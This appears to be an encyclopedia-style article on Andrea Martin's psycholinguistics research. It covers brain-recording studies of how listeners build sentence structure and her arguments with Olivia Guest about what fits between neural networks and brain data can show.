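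A separate experiment by Sanne ten Oever and colleagues, which the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics lists among the group's publications, suggests that the timing of neural activity can affect perception. They proposed that neurons representing common words need less input to become active, and so respond even at points in a slow rhythm when neurons are generally less excitable. As this predicts, people tended to perceive an ambiguous word as the more common word when it was played at such a point. The experiment used single words, so it did not test how people combine them.

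### A later response at surprising words

Martin proposed in 2016 that statistics are cues to structure. If so, an unexpected word should affect how the brain builds structure. In *Lexical Surprisal Shapes the Time Course of Syntactic Structure Building*, Slaats, Meyer and Martin (2024) looked for this effect in the delta-band activity of 24 Dutch listeners, who heard stories containing 8,551 words in 791 sentences. The researchers split the words at the median surprisal and estimated the response to completed constituents separately for each half.

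The response came later for surprising words, by about 150 milliseconds when surprisal came from a simple model that uses only the previous two words, and by about 190 milliseconds when it came from GPT-2. But surprising words also lasted longer (with the simple model, 0.32 seconds on average, against 0.17 for unsurprising words), and a longer word might take longer to process. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on 4,556 words, chosen so that the two groups had nearly identical durations, and the delays above come from this repeat. Dividing the words by surprisal predicted brain activity better than dividing them at random in the matched set, though not in the full set.

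People also recognise unexpected words more slowly, which could delay everything that follows. Slaats and colleagues checked for this by examining the response to word frequency, which they took as a sign of word recognition, and found no comparable delay. With the simple model, however, the responses for surprising and unsurprising words had an average correlation of only .22, and their shapes differed so much that it is hard to tell whether one is a delayed version of the other. Slow recognition could still cause at least part of the delay.

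All these effects are small. With only the control predictors, the correlation between predicted and measured activity was about .114, or roughly 1.3 percent of the variance. GPT-2 surprisal raised the correlation by about .0012, and the number of completed constituents raised it by about .0008. Low correlations are normal for this method because most brain activity during a story is unrelated to the predictors. But with improvements this small, choices in the analysis can change the result.

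### When does the brain build the structure?

In the analyses so far, a constituent counted once it was complete, but a listener may anticipate it. After "the", for example, a noun phrase is almost certain. Coopmans, de Hoop and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific neural dynamics extend syntax into the time domain*, compared three methods of parsing, or parsers. A bottom-up parser adds a constituent when all its parts have arrived, a left-corner parser adds it after the first part, and a top-down parser adds it before any part. For "the boy sleeps", all three build the same six pieces of structure, but at different times:

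| Parser | the | boy | sleeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Left-corner | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bottom-up | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The researchers used these counts to predict delta-band activity, with surprisal, entropy, word frequency and detailed measures of the sound as controls. Each count explained some activity that the other two did not. The top-down count had the strongest effect, mostly in the left temporal and frontal lobes, with peaks about 100 and 400 milliseconds after a word began. Its effect persisted when the researchers controlled for prosodic boundaries, while the effects of the other two weakened.

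They suggest that Dutch word order explains why the left-corner parser did poorly, although it has done well in studies of English. An English verb comes before its object, so the parser can start the verb phrase as soon as it reaches the verb. Dutch often puts the verb last, as in *een documentaire over het heelal gezien* ("seen a documentary about the universe", literally "a documentary about the universe seen"). A left-corner parser would have to wait until the end of the object to start the verb phrase.

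Coopmans and colleagues conclude that prediction is an important part of understanding Dutch, giving it a larger role than Martin's earlier work did. They say the brain seems to add structure early, but they don't claim that it builds sentences from the top down. Their parsers always choose the right structure, even when the words so far allow several, so the top-down count includes information about the rest of the sentence that a listener might not have.

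The result is hard to reconcile with that of Slaats and colleagues, who found that the bottom-up count improved the prediction and the top-down count made it worse. The two papers evidently use the same recordings, since the number of words, the listeners' average age and their comprehension scores are identical. The difference must therefore come from the analysis. The teams used different fitting procedures and controls for sound, and only Coopmans and colleagues began by estimating where in the brain the signals came from. Weissbart and Martin probably used some of the same recordings too, so the story studies are not three independent confirmations.

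The discrepancy may depend partly on which other predictors are in the model. In Slaats and colleagues' GPT-2 analysis, the top-down count on its own lowered the correlation by about .0009. Their coefficients imply that it would raise the correlation by about .0003 in a model that already contained surprisal, entropy and the bottom-up count. But the bottom-up count would still add more in such a model, about .0016, which is the reverse of the ranking in the later paper. The claim that Dutch listeners mainly build structure early is not secure until someone explains this reversal.

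The broader finding is more robust. In all three story studies, counts of structure improved predictions of the brain recordings even after the researchers accounted for surprisal. This is evidence against explaining comprehension by these word statistics alone, although such a fit may not reveal a mechanism. DYNALANG's hypothesis that structure and statistics support each other is a stronger claim, because two predictors can each improve the prediction without affecting one another. The best evidence for this hypothesis is the delay at surprising words.

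Some findings from other groups favour statistics over hierarchical structure. Stefan Frank and Rens Bod reported in 2011 that models with hierarchical structure predicted reading times no better than models that used only sequences of word classes. But Jonathan Brennan and John Hale found in 2019 that hierarchical structure did improve predictions of EEG recordings. In *What's Surprising About Surprisal* (2025), Slaats and Martin accept that word probability is an extremely good predictor of both reading times and brain activity. The Nijmegen story studies used GPT-2, which is far weaker than current language models. A stronger model might account for some of the effects that the group attributes to structure, though Slaats and colleagues cite evidence that larger models predict brain activity better only up to a point.

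Other studies' findings on timing conflict with those of Coopmans and colleagues. Giglio and colleagues used functional MRI while English speakers listened to people summarising a television episode, and found that bottom-up counts predicted brain activity better than top-down counts. Agmon and colleagues recorded EEG from Hebrew speakers during an unscripted story and found stronger responses to words that closed a clause than to words that opened one. Coopmans and colleagues suggest that listeners predict less when speech is full of hesitations and corrections. The studies also differ in language and recording method, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of Dutch word order. The four languages planned for DYNALANG would allow a fairer comparison if the group analyses all four in the same way.

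## Arguments with Olivia Guest about neural networks and the brain, 2020 to 2026

In the Nijmegen story studies, researchers drew conclusions about the brain from how well certain numbers predicted its activity. Martin has also written several papers with Olivia Guest, a computational cognitive scientist at Radboud University's Donders Institute, about when such conclusions are justified. The papers focus on predictions from artificial neural networks.

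On their first joint paper, Guest was affiliated with University College London and a research centre in Nicosia, Cyprus. By their second, published in 2023, Guest belonged to the Donders Institute and Martin's group, and Martin's Vidi grant supported both researchers.

### Turning a theory into a program

The first paper, *How computational modeling can force theory building in psychological science* (2021), is about modelling in general. Guest and Martin argue that psychologists test too many hunches and write down too few theories. They want researchers to turn a theory, which usually exists only in words, into a specification, such as mathematics or a flowchart, and then into an implementation, a program that runs. They argue that researchers can't learn much about a theory from data until they have taken these steps.

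They call inference a "path function", a term for quantities that depend on the route taken, such as the distance a hiker has walked. The hiker's altitude is not a path function because it depends only on where the hiker is now. On their view, two researchers with the same data can be entitled to different conclusions if one derived the prediction from a worked-out theory and the other guessed it.

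Their example is a pizzeria that offers two 12-inch pizzas for the price of one 18-inch pizza. If *N* is the number of pizzas and *R* the radius of each, the amount of food is

$$\varphi = N\pi R^2,$$

which gives about 226 square inches for the two small pizzas and 254 for the large one. When someone posted this fact on Twitter, many people reacted with surprise or disbelief. They had all learned the formula at school, but in their heads they were counting pizzas. Guest and Martin call this the "pizza problem": people agree on a theory, think they are applying it, and are in fact applying something else.

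Writing the program also led them to replace the multiplication in the formula with a sum over individual pizzas, so that an order could mix an 11-inch and a 13-inch pizza. This changed the specification but not the theory. Because everything is written down, a critic can point to the part that seems wrong. For example, someone who cares most about crust would compare circumferences and choose the two small pizzas, which total about 75 inches against 57 for the large one.

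The example is easier than most problems in psychology, where people usually disagree about which formula is right. Still, the standard is demanding, and Martin's own 2020 theory of sentence structure, which she never ran as a program, did not meet it.

### From a good fit to a shared mechanism

The 2023 paper is about cognitive computational neuroscience, which uses computer models to look for the mechanisms behind thought and behaviour. In a common type of study, researchers show the same pictures to a volunteer in a brain scanner and to a neural network. For every pair of pictures, they measure how much a brain region's responses differ and how much the network's differ, then correlate the two sets of differences. A high correlation means that the network and the brain region group the pictures in a similar way. The comparison does not cover how either one arrived at its grouping.

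Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, reconstruct how researchers reason from matches between neural networks and human data. P is the claim that the model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, and Q is the claim that the model does what humans do. Q has to mean that the model works as people do, not merely that it gives the same answers. The researchers argue that if P is true, then Q is true; P is true; therefore Q is true. One of Guest and Martin's examples is a 2015 paper in which Ramakrishnan and colleagues called networks that predict brain scans a "suitable computational basis" for visual processing in the brain.

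This form of argument is valid, so the weak point must be the conditional, "if P, then Q". Guest and Martin test it by looking at what researchers do when a network fails. An adversarial image has been altered, often too subtly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. In a well-known case, the network labels an obvious panda a gibbon. A network that makes this mistake is not doing what humans do, so if the conditional were true, the network would not correlate with human data either.

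Nobody concludes this, or could, because the correlation has already been measured. Researchers say that the network needs different training or an extra component, or that the mistake may be human-like. They are similarly unconcerned about networks with superhuman memory. It is reasonable to repair a model that fails, but researchers who treat its failures as local problems should also treat its successes as local.

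Guest and Martin think the conditional should be reversed, so that if a model does what people do, it will correlate with human data. The table shows what follows from each version.

| Conditional | Observation | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| If it fits, it works as people do | It fits | It works as people do | Yes, but the conditional is false |
| If it fits, it works as people do | It does not work as people do | It does not fit | Yes, but researchers don't draw this conclusion |
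| If it works as people do, it fits | It fits | It works as people do | No |
| If it works as people do, it fits | It does not fit | It does not work as people do | Yes |

The third row is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. The fourth row means that a bad fit can count against a model. With brain recordings, however, a bad fit must be judged carefully, because even a correct model of comprehension might account for little of the signal.

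A good fit proves little because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, a principle called multiple realizability. Guest and Martin illustrate it with two mantelpiece clocks that look identical and both tell the time, though one is clockwork and the other digital. Opening one would not show how the other works. Someone who assumed that clocks with the same face had the same mechanism might wrongly conclude that the digital clock needs winding.

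Some inferences from one case to another are fine. Guest and Martin borrow an example from the philosopher John Norton. If you know the melting point of one sample of an element, you know it for every sample, because elements are uniform. You can infer much less from the melting point of one piece of wax, because waxes differ in composition. The two inferences have the same logical form, but a fact about elements makes the first acceptable. Guest and Martin argue that we lack the fact we would need for networks and brains, since the brain's mechanisms are what the field is trying to discover.

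Guest and Martin concede that neural networks are highly useful models and that one might turn out to work exactly as the brain does. They also acknowledge that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. A doctor who diagnoses measles from a rash reasons this way, and is justified if they have considered the other illnesses that cause rashes. But Guest and Martin suspect that neuroscience does not yet have enough good explanations to choose between.

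They also ask defenders of networks to say which property of the networks is supposed to be the brain's mechanism. Networks and the brain both transform their inputs nonlinearly, but this is true of everything the brain does, so it explains nothing in particular. *The New Associationism* (2026) adds that the recent successes belong to many-layered networks trained by backpropagation (which adjusts connections by working backward from errors), typically in specific forms such as transformers, and not to neural networks in general. Anyone claiming a resemblance therefore has to say which features of which network matter.

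### Is a good fit still evidence?

Perhaps nobody commits this fallacy. Guest and Martin themselves say that nobody explicitly believes the conditional about something as complex as the brain. Some passages they quote are cautious, such as a 2004 claim that a model "may provide a good analog" to the human system. In others, "explain" could just mean "account for variance", as it does in statistics. Guest and Martin accept that a word like "may" makes the argument probabilistic, and reply that readers can still slip into the fallacy. That is plausible, but it makes the paper more convincing as a warning about wording than as an account of what neuroscientists believe.

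The more serious reply is that scientists rarely need proof. A good fit can make a shared mechanism more probable without establishing it. If *M* means that the network and the brain share a mechanism, and *F* that the network fits the data, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(M \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(F \mid M)\,P(M) + P(F \mid \text{not } M)\,P(\text{not } M)}.$$

To use invented numbers, suppose the probability of a shared mechanism is 0.1 before the experiment, and the network is certain to fit if the mechanism is shared. If networks with other mechanisms fit half the time, a good fit raises the probability to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.18. If they fit only 5 percent of the time, a good fit raises it to about 0.69.

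Guest and Martin anticipate this reply and answer that probabilistic arguments also need premises that are true of the world. This is correct, but the premise needed is now much weaker: a wrong mechanism must fit less often than the right one. Their argument therefore leaves open that a good fit is evidence for a mechanism. How strong that evidence is depends on the chance that a wrong mechanism would have fitted as well, which researchers seldom try to estimate.

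There are reasons to think this number is often high. Guest and Martin quote a 1988 complaint by Dominic Massaro that a single network could reproduce results implying mutually exclusive psychological processes. They also cite a cautionary paper by Guido Meijer in which neural activity in mice correlated with the price of a cryptocurrency. In an example from Martin's own research, DORA and a model by Frank and Yang both produced the brain's phrase and sentence rhythms, though only DORA combines words.

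Running more tests helps if the tests are independent. With the same starting probability and a 50 percent chance that a wrong mechanism passes each test, two good fits would raise the probability to 0.31 and five to 0.78. But a network that has learned which words are similar in meaning may fit many recordings for that one reason, in which case the fifth success adds little to the first. Passing a test that the main rival explanation would fail is stronger evidence, and Zhao and colleagues' Mandarin experiment was meant to be such a test.

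### Defenders of networks as models

Adrien Doerig and colleagues gave a different defence in *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2023). They drew on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that scientists should judge a research programme by whether it keeps generating new insights, since its core assumptions are often impossible to test directly. On this view, the failure of today's networks on adversarial images does not refute the approach, and a high correlation need not prove anything by itself. This explains why researchers repair their networks instead of abandoning them. But it does not answer Guest and Martin's main point, because a programme can be productive for decades while its models work differently from the brain.

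A more modest use of networks avoids the problem. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) defend language models as proofs of concept that can inform linguistics without replacing its theories. If a network learns a grammatical pattern from text without a built-in rule for it, then learning that pattern doesn't require such a rule. This conclusion doesn't depend on the network being similar to a child, and it doesn't explain how children learn the pattern.

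Multiple realizability was used earlier in this debate for a nearly opposite purpose. As *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) recounts, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that networks are at best implementations of symbolic systems. They reasoned that if the same thought processes can run on many kinds of hardware, psychologists can ignore the hardware, including networks. The 2024 paper disputes this, and holds that networks can help to form and evaluate theories of cognition even if they are only implementations. Guest and Martin use the principle but do not draw Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion. They want to know the mechanism, and argue that behaviour alone will not reveal it.

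In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model they had trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments, as a model of human cognition. They reported that the extra training also brought its internal activity closer to human brain recordings. *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that nobody had severely tested the model, and that it behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment because it lacks the basic limits of human cognition. Centaur had passed many tests, but nobody knew how many wrong mechanisms would have passed them too. Better performance by newer models does not by itself answer an argument about mechanism, since the two clocks in the illustration already agree perfectly despite having different mechanisms.

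*On Models, Prediction, and Scientific Roles Thereof* (2026), a commentary from Radboud University and the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, argues that cognitive models should not have to provide numerical predictions, because they are meant to connect theory with data rather than be fitted to it. This goes further than Guest and Martin's 2023 paper, which called a good fit necessary but not sufficient. A model without numerical predictions can still fail by getting the pattern of results wrong, but it is harder to say when a poor fit counts against it.

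### Connectionism and "small cakes"

Guest and Martin extended the argument to the history of connectionism, the approach that explains the mind with networks of simple units. *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, published in *Psychological Review* in 2025, distinguishes a classical and a modern tendency within connectionism, which have different goals, mechanisms and scientific questions. Guest and Martin mainly claim that researchers often fail to follow their own arguments through, and so end up with a practice that contradicts itself. Guest (2026) presented the analysis at a University of Sussex seminar that March, in *The metatheoretical calculus of connectionism*.

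Martin and Guest consider the universal approximation theorem insufficient to show that a neural network can model whatever the brain computes. Under the theorem, a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as you like. But the theorem does not guarantee that training will find the right network, and a network's ability to imitate any function is no reason to expect it to use the brain's mechanism.

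The *Psychological Review* paper also suggests that better theorising could end the cycle of AI "summers" and "winters", in which enthusiasm and funding rise and then collapse. This seems optimistic, because governments and companies provide most of that funding and mainly care whether the technology works.

The other 2025 paper, Guest and Martin's PhilSci-Archive preprint *Are Neurocognitive Representations 'Small Cakes'?*, is about representations, the internal states that are supposed to stand for things in the world. The title comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske's remark that a recipe for cake cannot list a cake as an ingredient, even a small one. In the same way, a theory of thought should not contain a small thinker.

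Their main example is the cognitive map. In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman concluded that animals find their way using knowledge like that in a map. Neuroscientists later found cells in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, that fire when an animal is in a particular place, and many now say these cells form the map. Guest and Martin ask who reads it. If another part of the brain does, that part needs the ability to use maps, which is what the theory was meant to explain. They argue that in practice the reader is the scientist, who can see both the landmarks and the recordings and notices that they correlate. They quote Edwin Guthrie's 1935 objection to Tolman that charts do not control the movements of the ship.

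The standard way out of this regress comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued in the 1970s that inner readers are harmless as long as each is simpler than the system it helps to explain, until the last ones are simple enough to be machines. A circuit can turn the activity of place cells into a command to go left without understanding maps. Guest and Martin could accept this, since they ask for roughly the same thing. They want theorists to treat navigation as the thing to explain and then specify the operations that produce it. Once someone has specified the circuit, though, the circuit explains the navigation, and the word "map" adds little.

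They see the same problem in AI, where developers train models on labels and ratings from people, so some of what looks like the machine's own ability is human work. This is a fair point about who deserves credit for the ability, but a weaker argument that the model lacks it, because the trained model runs without the raters and people also learn from being corrected.

In the 2025 paper, Guest and Martin also separate two terms they had equated in 2023, when they wrote of "mechanisms, also known as substrates or implementations". They now say that anyone who takes multiple realizability seriously must not use "substrate" and "mechanism" interchangeably. The change matters for their earlier argument because, if a mechanism were just a physical material, no program on a chip could share one with a brain, and there would be nothing to investigate. Under the newer usage, a chip and a brain could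 go through the same computational steps, so whether a given network does is a question for experiments.

### Public remarks on language models

Martin is less restrained about large language models on social media. In November 2025, the post pinned to her Bluesky profile was the opening of a mock ode titled "Give me literally Anything* instead of Large Language Models" and signed "Lady Byronadrea LLMartin". The asterisk led to a note that also excluded predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and passes on mainly the errors. The opening gives no argument, but the note is consistent with the doubts about prediction that Martin published in 2016.
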